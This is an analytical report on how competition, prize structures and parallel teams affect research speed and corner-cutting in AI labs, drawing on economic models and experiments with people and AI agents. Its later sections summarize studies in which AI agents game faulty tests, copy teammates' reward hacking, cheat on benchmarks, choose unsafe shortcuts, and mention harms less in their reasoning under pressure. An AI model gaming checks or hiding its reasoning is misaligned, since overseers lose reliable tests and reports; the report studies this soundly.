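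AI agents that write code may weaken the case for splitting compute. AI 2027 predicts that once coding is automated, giving a team five times the compute will make it about five times as fast, so a would rise to about 1. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and OpenAI expects compute may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment time to remain a constraint even with abundant AI labour. They also suggested running smaller experiments, which would let more teams share the same cluster.

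The prediction would be wrong if labs that split the compute for their final training run among rival teams produced equally good models just as quickly. It would also be wrong if having more small teams work on different early ideas led to no more discoveries from the same compute. If several teams did better than one even when they all followed the same well-understood approach, the more likely cause would be that competition made them work harder, not that they learned more by trying different ideas.

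### Stepping on toes

The calculation above counts every discovery, including one that another team has already made. Economists represent this kind of overlap with an exponent, usually written λ. It comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who objected that earlier growth models predicted an effect of scale that data from industrialized economies did not show. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the equation for AI research as

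rate of progress = δRᐟA¹⁻ᵝ, with the exponent ᐟ standing for λ.

Progress is proportional to research output R raised to the power λ, which lies between 0 and 1. A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If λ is 1, doubling research output doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling output raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. Informal forecasts of AI progress have used λ values of 0.4 and 0.7, for which four times the research output gives 1.7 and 2.6 times the pace, respectively.

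λ and a are easy to confuse but have nearly opposite implications. When a is low, extra compute does little for one team, which is a reason to give some of it to another. A low λ means teams already repeat each other's work, so another team helps only if it does something different. The two effects can cancel. With a at 0.5, four teams make discoveries twice as fast as one, but if half of those discoveries are repeats, the lab makes new discoveries no faster than one team would.

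Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for AI research. Tadepalli points out that historical data identify it only in combination with other parameters. One such combination is λη/β, the return to research on efficiency, where η is how strongly better technology raises the amount of research a unit of compute can do. Tadepalli's central estimate of λη/β is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A director choosing how many teams to fund needs to know λ itself, but a λ of 1 with η/β at 1.07 fits the central estimate as well as a λ of 0.5 with η/β at 2.14.

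Others doubt even the combined estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates for three areas of AI software fall on both sides of the threshold at which progress would become self-reinforcing, and that they rely on very imperfect measures of research effort and results. A critic commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would mistake the formality of such estimates for evidence.

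Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes the equation itself. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could produce any pace of progress, but no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the means of dividing and recombining the work. If an approach needs ten week-long experiments in a row, adding a second team to it cannot cut the time to five weeks. Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test several changes at once, could raise the limit on how fast research can go.

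Trammell also expects copies of one AI model to overlap more than people do, at least for now, because their biases are highly correlated. He writes that "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. A lab that replaces two human teams with two groups of identical agents may therefore lose much of the parallel-path effect.

Trammell says the limits on parallel research have barely been studied, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks but did no better on the fourth, which involved training a small language model.

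Overlap should be less of a problem inside one lab than in a whole economy, since colleagues can look at each other's results, but a prize gives them a reason to withhold those results. The models therefore predict more repeated work, especially repeated failures, where teams compete and keep their records private than where a director assigns approaches and everyone reads the same log. The prediction fails if competing teams choose approaches as varied as the director would have chosen. Counting similar experiments would not be enough to test it, because some repetition is worthwhile.

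### When repetition is useful

Suppose a lab plans to use a new method in a large training run. The method has an 80% chance of working as reported, and if it doesn't, the lab will waste $30 million. A second team can repeat the experiment for $1 million. The repeat always confirms a real result and exposes a false one 90% of the time. It therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $30 million = $5.4 million, more than five times its cost.

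If the result passes, the chance that it is false drops to 2.4%. A third experiment would save only about $0.66 million, so it would not be worth running. The second experiment would not be worth running either if the lab is planning a small run in which a false result would waste only $1 million, because the expected saving is then $180,000.

A second team's experiment is a useful check only if it can expose a mistake in the first. If both teams use the same faulty code, they will probably get the same wrong answer. Teams that share everything avoid duplicating work by accident, but they are worse at checking each other's results. A lab could let teams share their results and lists of failures, but ask the second team to write its own test code for the few findings that a large run depends on.

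Overlap is mostly waste when a team repeats a failure because nobody told it about the first attempt, or when it finishes its own version of a method after the lab has adopted an equivalent one.

### Who should cut corners

The shortcut model predicts little or no corner-cutting when prizes are small, and more as the prize spread grows, unless inspection also becomes stricter. In the earlier audit example, the trailing team had more to gain from a shortcut than the leader did under good inspection, but less under weak inspection. A team that is too far behind has little reason to cut corners. If it trailed an honest rival by 100 points, the same 30-point shortcut would add less than one percentage point to its chance of winning. With good inspection, corner-cutting should therefore be most common among teams that are behind but still in contention. If leaders cut more corners than their pursuers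 in a lab with frequent, reliable inspections, that would count against the theory.

A deadline adds to the temptation to take shortcuts. Suppose the director will choose a winner in four weeks, but a team needs four weeks to make its model cheaper and another week to test its safety. The team can finish on time only if it skips the tests. If nobody will discover the omission until after the promotion, the expected penalty may be too small to deter the team. Shortcuts should therefore be more common just before decisions about budgets and promotions, and an unexpected extension should reduce them.

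The theory would lose support if teams with the same deadline but no rival took shortcuts just as often, or if shortcuts did not increase when a lab raised the prize without changing inspection. The comparison has to account for competition from other companies, which can pressure every team in a lab whether or not the lab ranks them.

The number of reported shortcuts is a poor measure of how many teams take, because stricter labs catch a larger share. A lab with ten shortcuts that detects 20% of them reports two, while a lab with four that detects 75% reports three and looks worse. Outsiders could provide better evidence by rerunning the safety tests for both winning and losing teams. A study also needs to measure useful work, because a contest that increases shortcuts may still be worthwhile if it produces much more of that work.

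### If rival labs merged

Some people have proposed merging competing AI companies into one national or international project, partly to stop them from racing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. It concludes that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western projects, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow separate companies, and "there could still be some racing between teams within a single project".

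The tournament models support that reservation, because team leaders under a single owner would still compete for promotions and compute.

The owner could, however, set the prizes, the inspections and the rules for sharing results. In the shortcut model, halving the prize spread from 4 to 2 and raising the expected penalty from 0.2 to about 0.56 would stop the shortcuts, but the teams would also work half as hard. An owner who wants the project to go slowly might readily accept the reduced effort.

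Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a coalition of countries run the project and contract the development to one or more companies. The member countries would agree to stop training the most advanced models for AI research outside the project. This monopoly is meant to let the developer slow down. According to the proposal, even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable.

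If it hired several companies, however, they might compete for the next contract as hard as they once competed for customers. The ban would also eliminate the losers' outside offers. In the bonus example, a $300,000 offer from a competitor reduced the cost of losing. Without that offer, the full $709,000 spread would apply again, and both effort and the temptation to cut corners would recover. To produce the same pressure, the project would need smaller prizes than separate labs do.

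A merger also affects speed. By the earlier calculation, four equal labs that pooled their compute for a final run would double their rate of progress if a were 1.5. If they also merged their early research into one team, and a were 0.5 at that stage, they would halve their rate of progress there. A merged project could avoid that loss by keeping several research teams and combining their compute only for the largest runs. Forethought's 2024 note says a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative, and that these drawbacks could offset the gain from pooling compute. Researchers could also no longer take a rejected idea to another company, which today sometimes corrects a director's mistake.

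The 2024 note tentatively suggests that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The 2026 note tentatively favours an international project in which no single country would control superintelligence, but it also raises concerns about power and bureaucracy. Neither estimates how much racing would remain inside a centralized project.

Competition between companies can also encourage safety. The 2024 note says companies may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merged project would have fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose its failures. Rival teams inside the project could do some of that work, but the director whose decisions they might need to criticise would also control their budgets.

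## Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents

The predictions so far come from models in which people work out what each choice is worth to them. A controlled experiment can test whether real people behave that way. The researcher changes one feature of a contest, such as the size of the prize, and randomly assigns participants to each version. If the groups behave differently, the change is the likely cause. Comparing two real labs cannot isolate the effect of prize size, because the lab with larger prizes probably differs from the other in many other ways.

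These contests are artificial, however. Participants are usually students or online volunteers who play for an hour or two and earn perhaps €20. Their "effort" is often a number they choose, and a shortcut harms nobody outside the game. An experiment can therefore show that larger prizes cause sabotage among such people, but not how much sabotage to expect from researchers who have worked together for years and want the same promotion.

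### Prizes, effort and sabotage

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports an early test of Lazear and Rosen's theory. Participants chose a number that stood for effort, and higher numbers cost them more. Average effort was close to the prediction, but individual effort varied widely, more than when the experimenters paid participants for each unit of output. The theory may therefore predict average effort fairly well in a company with hundreds of competitors, but be a poor guide to what two particular teams will do.

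In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) added the option to damage rivals. Their 336 participants were students in Bonn and Erfurt, who played in groups of one employer and three workers. In each of 30 rounds, the employer chose the total pay and how much more the best worker would receive than the other two. Each worker then chose levels of effort, which raised their own output, and sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Both were costly, and luck could raise or lower a worker's output by up to 60 units.

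Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread. The table shows the average change per worker compared with rounds when all three workers got equal pay, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +7.1 (+14) | +4.4 (+4) | −1.5 (+6) |
| 96 | +13.4 (+28) | +5.3 (+8) | +2.8 (+12) |
| 144 | +17.6 (+42) | +6.4 (+12) | +4.9 (+18) |
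| 192 | +20.9 (+56) | +8.2 (+16) | +4.7 (+24) |

Two rivals sabotage each worker. At the largest spread, a worker put in 20.9 more units of effort but lost about 16 units to the extra sabotage, so output rose by only 4.7. At the smallest spread, output may have fallen, though the change is too small to distinguish from chance. Sabotage cancelled at least about three quarters of the extra effort, compared with the entire benefit of a larger prize in the earlier two-team example.

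When the employer doubled total pay from 300 to 600 but kept the same spread, effort rose by about 9 units and sabotage hardly changed. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret this as workers returning a favour. Workers could also have repaid the employer by sabotaging less, but that would have made them less likely to win, while more effort made them more likely to win. Under the experiment's payoff rules, the extra output was worth about 71 points to the employer, who had to pay 90 points for it.

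These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the effect of the prize spread, because the employer chose the spread rather than having it assigned at random. An employer might have offered a large prize to a group that was already working hard, or stopped offering one after a round of heavy sabotage. The evidence on wording and communication is stronger in this respect, because those rules were fixed for a whole session.

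In most sessions the instructions used neutral terms, so workers chose "number A" and "number B". In others they referred to an employer, employees, work and sabotage. Average sabotage was 9.5 units with the neutral wording and 7.1 with the explicit wording. Most of the reduction came in rounds with equal pay, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. In rounds with a prize, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance. The explicit wording also changed several terms at once, so the word "sabotage" may not account for the whole reduction. A lab might prevent some sabotage by stating plainly that withholding a bug fix is sabotage, but the statement probably wouldn't offset a large prize.

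Communication made more difference. When all four players could exchange text messages, sabotage fell to 4.4 units, effort rose from 34.3 to 43.6, and output more than doubled. Much of this happened because groups abandoned the contest and employers paid everyone equally. Employers did this in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% without messages, and workers responded with high effort. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

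Employers seem to have understood the danger of sabotage. They offered a prize in about 85% of rounds when the experimenters ruled out sabotage, compared with 59% when workers could sabotage each other. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, in which employers offered smaller prize spreads when participants could destroy a rival's whole output.

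Rivals can also do damage when they judge each other's work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had participants do a real task and let them influence how their competitors' performance was measured. Participants expected unfair reviews and worked less as a result, which could turn the tournament's effect on effort from positive to negative. This is a problem for the earlier suggestion that rivals make good inspectors. It is useful to a lab when rivals can prove that a team skipped a test, but letting their opinions count towards the team's score may discourage the team from working at all.

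All these experiments concern individuals. For teams, the nearest evidence in Harbring and Irlenbusch's survey of earlier work comes from football. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied a rule change that raised the reward for winning a match. For comparison, they used another competition between the same teams, where the reward stayed the same. After the change, teams fielded more forwards and took more shots, but they also used more defenders and received more yellow cards. These are rough measures of effort and sabotage, since a team can field more defenders without sabotaging its opponent.

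### Making managers share the fine

Wu and Bayer tested their prediction that splitting a low fine between a contestant and a manager can increase cheating. In Adelaide, 248 participants played the game from the earlier model, in which both members of a team state whether they want to cheat. Two teams competed for a prize of 90 in 20 rounds, and a team that cheated had a 25% chance of being caught.

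The contestant either paid the whole fine or paid two thirds while the manager paid one third, which is how they split the prize. The table shows how often participants chose to cheat. Wu and Bayer added the fine of 40 later to make the predicted increase as likely as possible to appear.

| Fine | Who pays | Predicted cheating | Observed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant only | 50% | 61% |
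| 65 | Both | 25% | 53% |
| 55 | Contestant only | 50% | 62% |
| 55 | Both | 75% | 62% |
| 40 | Contestant only | 50% | 58% |
| 40 | Both | 100% | 63% |

The predicted increase at a fine of 55 did not occur. At 40, a small difference came mostly from the early rounds and had shrunk to under four percentage points by the end. At the highest fine, sharing the fine reduced cheating, by about 11 percentage points in the last ten rounds. The evidence for this reduction is suggestive but not strong, since the p-value of 0.073 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

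The model's predictions were wrong mainly for the managers. It predicted that managers who paid a third of a fine of 55 would always cheat, and that those who paid a third of a fine of 65 never would. But 62% of managers chose to cheat at the lower fine and 56% at the higher one, compared with 80% when they paid nothing. Being liable at all seems to have mattered more to them than the exact amount. Contestants cheated more when someone else paid part of the fine, as the model predicted.

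The result may not carry over fully to a lab, because a manager there can also hide a shortcut or pressure an engineer, which the participants could not do.

### A race with a safety cost

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the experiment closest to the question of speed and safety. Pairs of online participants played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

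The winner then risked losing everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The temptation to make unsafe choices is strong. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its average length, and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players are always safe, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it. That player's expected score is 99 points, and the rival gets about 9. If both are always unsafe, they tie again and expect only about 7 points each. Like the shortcuts in the two-team tournament, unsafe steps cancel out when both players take them, but here they also leave both players much worse off.

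Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration guards against mistaking chance patterns for real effects, since anyone who searches a large data set will eventually find some. They predicted that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate gambling task would choose unsafe development less often. But unsafe choices were almost equally common at 60% and 90%, and people's choices in the gambling task did not predict them.

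After seeing these results, the researchers recruited a third group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group chose unsafe development more often than either of the others. So people responded to risk, but not to the difference between a high risk and a very high one. The comparison is weaker than a preregistered test because the researchers added it after the first results surprised them and recruited the third group after the other two.

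The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so it can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were nearly twice as high if their rival had just made one. The odds were only about a third higher (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which accounts for some pairs choosing unsafe development more often throughout. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

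The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, with a p-value of 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. For players who had just been unsafe, the same estimates show slightly more unsafe choices among those who were ahead. The theory of gambling predicts that a trailing competitor will take more risk, but these data support that prediction only weakly.

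The design also favours risk-taking by players who are behind, because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback from the risks they took. In a lab, by contrast, a team that skips safety tests and loses the contest may still have released something harmful or left faulty code for others to use.

Every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The unsafe option also paid more in each round, and someone working alone might have chosen it too. A direct test would include players who have no rival, or vary the size of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list the lack of variation in competition among the study's limitations.

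### Language models in the same race

AI labs now use language models as researchers, so it matters whether models behave as people do when they compete. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race and compared them with the human participants.

Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Changing the model behind a lab's research agents might therefore affect how often they take shortcuts more than any plausible change in the prize would.

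Even GPT-5.4-nano, whose average almost matched the human average, did not play like people. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but every run of Claude Opus 5 fit one of the same two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's runs fit none of the eleven. Copies of one model may behave more uniformly than a group of people, which fits Trammell's worry about overlap. However, this experiment measured caution, not the choice of research ideas.

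The models also reacted to different things. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as the theory of gambling predicts. But when one sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the rates changed to 50% when last and 63% when leading, which contradicts the theory.

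A model can make a plausible choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the same rules. More capable models would probably do better, but the test is a reason to check that a model can follow the game before interpreting its choices as a considered response to incentives.

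### Shortcuts among AI agents

A lab that runs many agents at once may want them to share their work so that they don't repeat each other's failures. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows a danger of such sharing in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

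In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, before the file contained anything to imitate, 33% of the agents in teams cheated.

Being in a team did not explain the cheating. Only the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 out of 68 cheated. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks would predict, because the sentence tied agents' success to the part of the job that the tests measured. Labs should also be careful before blaming rivalry for shortcuts, since people who form competing teams usually rewrite the instructions too.

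Imitation then made the problem much worse. Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Showing in the file that the cheating had been rejected helped little. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Something similar happens with people. Wu and Bayer cite an experiment by Kocher and colleagues in which people were more likely to be dishonest after observing or discussing dishonesty in their group. They also cite Pierce and Snyder's study of more than three million vehicle emissions tests, which found that inspectors adjusted to the ethical standards of the firm they worked for.

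Vaid's agents were teammates and did not compete for a prize, so the spread of cheating does not depend on rivalry. This spread complicates the case for sharing, because a common record can also pass a shortcut from one team to all the others. In the earlier models, each shortcut was a separate decision. If shortcuts spread by example, catching the first one matters far more than catching the tenth. A lab could check work before adding it to the common record and leave out rejected shortcuts, since labeling them "rejected" did little to stop agents from copying them.

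Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cheating more broadly in *CHEATBENCH*, giving nine AI agents assignments that offered an opportunity to cheat. One of the ten categories of assignment presented the work as an entry in a competition. In that category, three agents never cheated and three always did. The same model could also behave differently in different software. Muse Spark 1.3 never cheated in the competition category when it ran in its developer's own agent program, but always did in a general-purpose one.

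Those figures don't measure the effect of competition, because every agent in the category was told that it was competing. Comparing categories wouldn't isolate that effect either, because they also differ in the kind of work and the kind of temptation. Separately, a change to a chess task shows that the description of a contest can matter. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to demonstrate chess ability with other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. The new wording probably made it clearer that the agent was supposed to play for itself.

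### When the less harmful agents won

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the agents that did less harm finished ahead, whereas in the tournament models teams are tempted to cut corners because doing so helps them win. Ten AI models played investors who chose internet memes to post in online communities and earned points when a post was popular. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented a false claim as fact. A harmful post could earn a high score, but it had a 30% chance of being removed, and the instructions warned the agents that this could happen.

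Sakib and colleagues first ran each model alone, with and without a rule that it had to earn enough to stay in the game. The rule raised the share of harmful choices in all ten models, by about 15 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in the first round, before agents could fall behind or watch a rival succeed. Under the rule, the models also mentioned the harm less often in their written reasoning. When asked about 92 memes on their own, they called 88% harmful, but under pressure to survive they acknowledged the harm in only 53% of the same memes. A lab that relies on reading its agents' reasoning may therefore learn less from it when the agents are under more pressure.

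The researchers then put all ten models in one tournament, where each could see the others' scores. The three that chose harmful memes least often, between 22% and 23% of the time, took the first three places. The two that chose them most often, about 90% of the time, came last with roughly half the winner's score. Nine of the ten would have scored higher if each harmful choice had instead earned that model's average result from harmless, funny memes.

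This is partly because Sakib and colleagues chose payoffs that made the harmful option worse on average in every event, after allowing for removals. The tournament therefore doesn't show that harmful shortcuts lose in general, and they may well do better on average in a lab that rarely checks its teams' work. The weakest models may also have made the most harmful choices, in which case some of the difference in rank reflects ability.

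The more useful finding for a lab is that agents took shortcuts that didn't benefit them. In the earlier shortcut model, a high enough expected penalty stops corner-cutting because teams weigh it against the gain. These agents seem to have assumed that provocative posts would do well and to have misjudged the risk, so a penalty that would deter someone who calculates correctly may not deter them.

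Agents chose harmful memes in 63% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 35% of other rounds. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment does not deter the agents. The figures don't establish that removal makes agents choose harmful memes more often, because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals, and so account for more of the rounds after a removal.

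The tournament results also don't support the prediction that competitors gamble when they are behind. Agents in the lower half of the standings chose harmful memes 38% of the time, and those in the upper half did so 37% of the time. However, harmful choices had a lower average payoff in this game, so trailing agents had less reason to gamble than if the risky option had been as good on average.

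### Dividing a fixed research budget

Researchers can also use AI agents to test ways of dividing research effort, because agents can run the same project many times from the same starting point. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, compared two ways for an agent to use a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In AutoResearch, which is close to a pure series strategy, the agent changes its current version, keeps the change if it helps, and tries again. In PrimeScientist, the agent keeps a tree of alternative plans, including some it has not yet tried, and decides after each result which branch to develop further.

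The agent starts by spreading its attempts across branches and concentrates them as its budget runs out. Its chance of choosing a branch is proportional to the branch's average score raised to a power. That power is one divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of ten. If one branch has averaged 0.8 and another 0.4, the agent is about twice as likely to choose the better branch when nearly all the budget remains, four times as likely when half remains, and 16 times as likely when a quarter remains. The earlier models also favored trying several approaches at first and then keeping fewer, because tests became more expensive. Here, early attempts are worth more because the agent has more budget left in which to use what it learns, even though later attempts use no more of the budget than early ones.

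On 12 tasks in which agents had to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist's average score was 0.774, 10.3% higher than AutoResearch's 0.702. PrimeScientist also made about half as many attempts per task, 13.3 compared with 27. However, Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per task, and much of the advantage came from a single task, without which it falls to under 4%.

They repeated part of the comparison with a smaller model on six programming tasks, running each method three times. Both methods scored 0.436 on average, but PrimeScientist needed 21.6 attempts and AutoResearch 28.4. The evidence that careful allocation saves attempts is therefore more reliable than the evidence that it produces better research. It did not save tokens, because both methods had the same token budget and PrimeScientist used part of it for planning. Saving attempts would help a lab most if each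 attempt also used a lot of compute for training or testing, which the token budget did not count.

To isolate the effect of the rule for choosing a branch, Yu and colleagues compared a changing power with powers fixed at zero, three and ten, keeping everything else the same. The changing power had the highest average score over six tasks, 0.537. Strongly favouring the best branch throughout (ten) scored 0.507, choosing at random (zero) scored 0.502, and the middle setting (three) scored lowest, 0.452. The middle setting's low score suggests that balancing the two extremes is not what mattered. Each version was run only two or three times, so some of these differences may be luck.

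PrimeScientist tries one plan at a time, whereas MELD, the system by Tang and colleagues, runs several agents in parallel under a coordinating model. In each round, the coordinator gives every agent an earlier result to build on and a question to investigate, and each agent proposes an experiment. Both the coordinator and the agents continue to learn during the project.

MELD had the highest average score on 20 of 22 machine-learning tasks, over three runs of each. On the 12 tasks from one of the two benchmarks, its combined score was 0.748, against 0.684 for the next best system. Its coordinator and researchers used a small model with four billion parameters, while most competing systems used commercial models for the same role. A small, well-organized group of agents can evidently compete with larger models. But MELD differs from its competitors in more than its coordinator, so we can't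 tell from the ranking how much of the advantage comes from assigning directions.

Tang and colleagues also reward the agents differently from a tournament. After each round, every agent receives credit for how much the whole group has improved its collection of results, with most weight on the best ones. An agent gains nothing by outscoring another, so it has no reason to withhold a result or to choose a popular direction for a chance at a share of the prize. MELD's results therefore support parallel work under one coordinator, but they don't show whether ranking the agents against each other would have made them faster.

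## Software contests and races between scientists

Unlike MELD's agents, programmers in online contests and scientists trying to publish a discovery first have a reason to beat their rivals. They have more at stake than participants in a laboratory game worth €20, because money, job offers and their reputations depend on the result.

But most of these rivals are strangers or work for different universities. No single owner pays for all their work, so nobody can stop one rival's project, pass on its results or assign it a different approach. These rivals also can't do much harm by withholding help, because nobody expects them to give any. We can learn from these rivalries how competition affects effort and care, but not how much duplication a director could prevent, or whether colleagues would sabotage each other as participants did in laboratory experiments.

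### Adding rivals to a software contest

TopCoder, a company that develops software through contests, also holds regular competitions in which programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. A computer tests the solutions, and a correct one earns more points the sooner the programmer submits it. The company divides several hundred entrants into groups of up to 20. Entrants all get the same problems, but they compete mainly within their own group.

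Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied the stronger of TopCoder's two divisions from 2001 to 2007. Several groups worked on each of 645 problems, giving 9,661 observations of one group on one problem. Group sizes varied because the number of entrants was rarely a multiple of 20 and some people did not turn up. The researchers compared groups that had the same problem and adjusted for contestants' past ratings. TopCoder only settled on random assignment to groups in 2004, so the earlier data are less like an experiment.

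TopCoder also records which areas of knowledge each problem draws on, such as geometry or sorting. About half the problems draw on a single area, and these usually have a standard solution method. Boudreau and colleagues treated problems that combine several areas as more uncertain. In one of these, contestants used geometry, graph theory and other mathematics to calculate the probability that basketball players would score while opponents interfered. A contestant wrote afterwards that "almost everybody solved it differently".

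The table shows the estimated effect of adding one rival to a group, in points. The average score was about 283.

| | All problems | One area of knowledge | Several areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower the average score by about 40 points on a simple problem and 12 on an uncertain one. The best score would fall by 27 points on the simple problem but rise by 11 on the uncertain one. This fits Terwiesch and Xu's theory that extra contestants discourage each other but also add attempts.

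Boudreau and colleagues do not give a standard error for the rise in the best score, but their other figures imply one of about 1.9 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. There is stronger evidence that extra rivals lower the best score on simple problems and do less harm on uncertain ones.

Difficulty may also explain part of the difference. Of the 338 people who opened the basketball problem, only 47 solved it. If each contestant independently had that 14% chance, going from 15 contestants to 20 would raise the chance of at least one correct solution from 89% to 95%. A simpler problem, about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table, drew 264 submissions, of which 82% were correct. At that rate, 15 contestants would almost certainly include a success, so adding five more would barely improve the chance of a solution and could discourage the others. Extra attempts are more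 valuable on a hard problem even if everyone knows which method to use.

Additional rivals discouraged contestants even when there was no cash prize. About a third of the contests offered one, and in the rest, each added rival lowered the average score by 5.7 points. Contestants also cared about their public ratings, which some employers use in hiring. A lab that publishes a ranking of its teams may therefore create a tournament even if it pays no bonus for first place.

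The researchers could not observe effort directly. Contestants all had 75 minutes, so they could concentrate harder but not work longer, whereas a research team can do both.

A bigger limitation is that the group had between 15 and 20 members in 99% of the observations. A director choosing between one team and two can't learn much from what happens when a sixteenth competitor joins fifteen others. In the tournament models, the second competitor raises effort instead of lowering it.

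### Which contestants try harder

Contestants differ in ways the average does not show. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, examined 755 TopCoder contests from 2005 to 2007, all with cash prizes and random assignment. They followed 2,775 contestants and estimated how each person's score would change if a group grew from 17 to 19.

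When facing extra rivals, the weakest contestants scored about the same, most of the others did worse, and the very strongest did better. Only about 5% of the observations came from contestants with ratings high enough for extra rivals to improve their scores.

A weak contestant has little chance of winning, so adding a rival barely changes their incentive to try. A contestant of average ability already has many close competitors, and one more makes effort less worthwhile. Only the strongest contestants have a reason to try harder when a rival is added, as in Korpeoglu's theory.

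The 2011 results fit this pattern less well. The 90th percentile of scores fell by 9.4 points for each added rival, while the median fell by only 1.7. Both findings can be true, because a high score on one problem doesn't always come from a highly rated contestant, and most of the earlier contests had no cash prize. Still, a lab's best team may not respond to new rivals by working harder.

Boudreau and colleagues also fitted a tournament model to the 2015 data and used it to simulate other rules. If groups grew from 14 members to 25, the average score would fall by 41 points, while the score of a contestant at the very top of the ability range would rise by 386. Most of these group sizes are outside the observed range, so the figures depend on the model being right.

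The same model predicts that dividing contestants more finely by ability would help those near the top of each new division, who would have a better chance of winning. Those near the bottom would do worse because they would no longer have weaker rivals close behind them. Matching a lab's teams by strength could therefore motivate some and make others give up.

### Paying rivals to find faults

TopCoder also uses rivalry to check solutions. After the 75 minutes of programming, contestants have 15 minutes to read the code of others in their group. Anyone who thinks a rival's program is faulty can submit a test case that should make it fail. If the program fails, the challenger gains 50 points and the rival loses every point for that problem. If it passes, the challenger loses 25 points.

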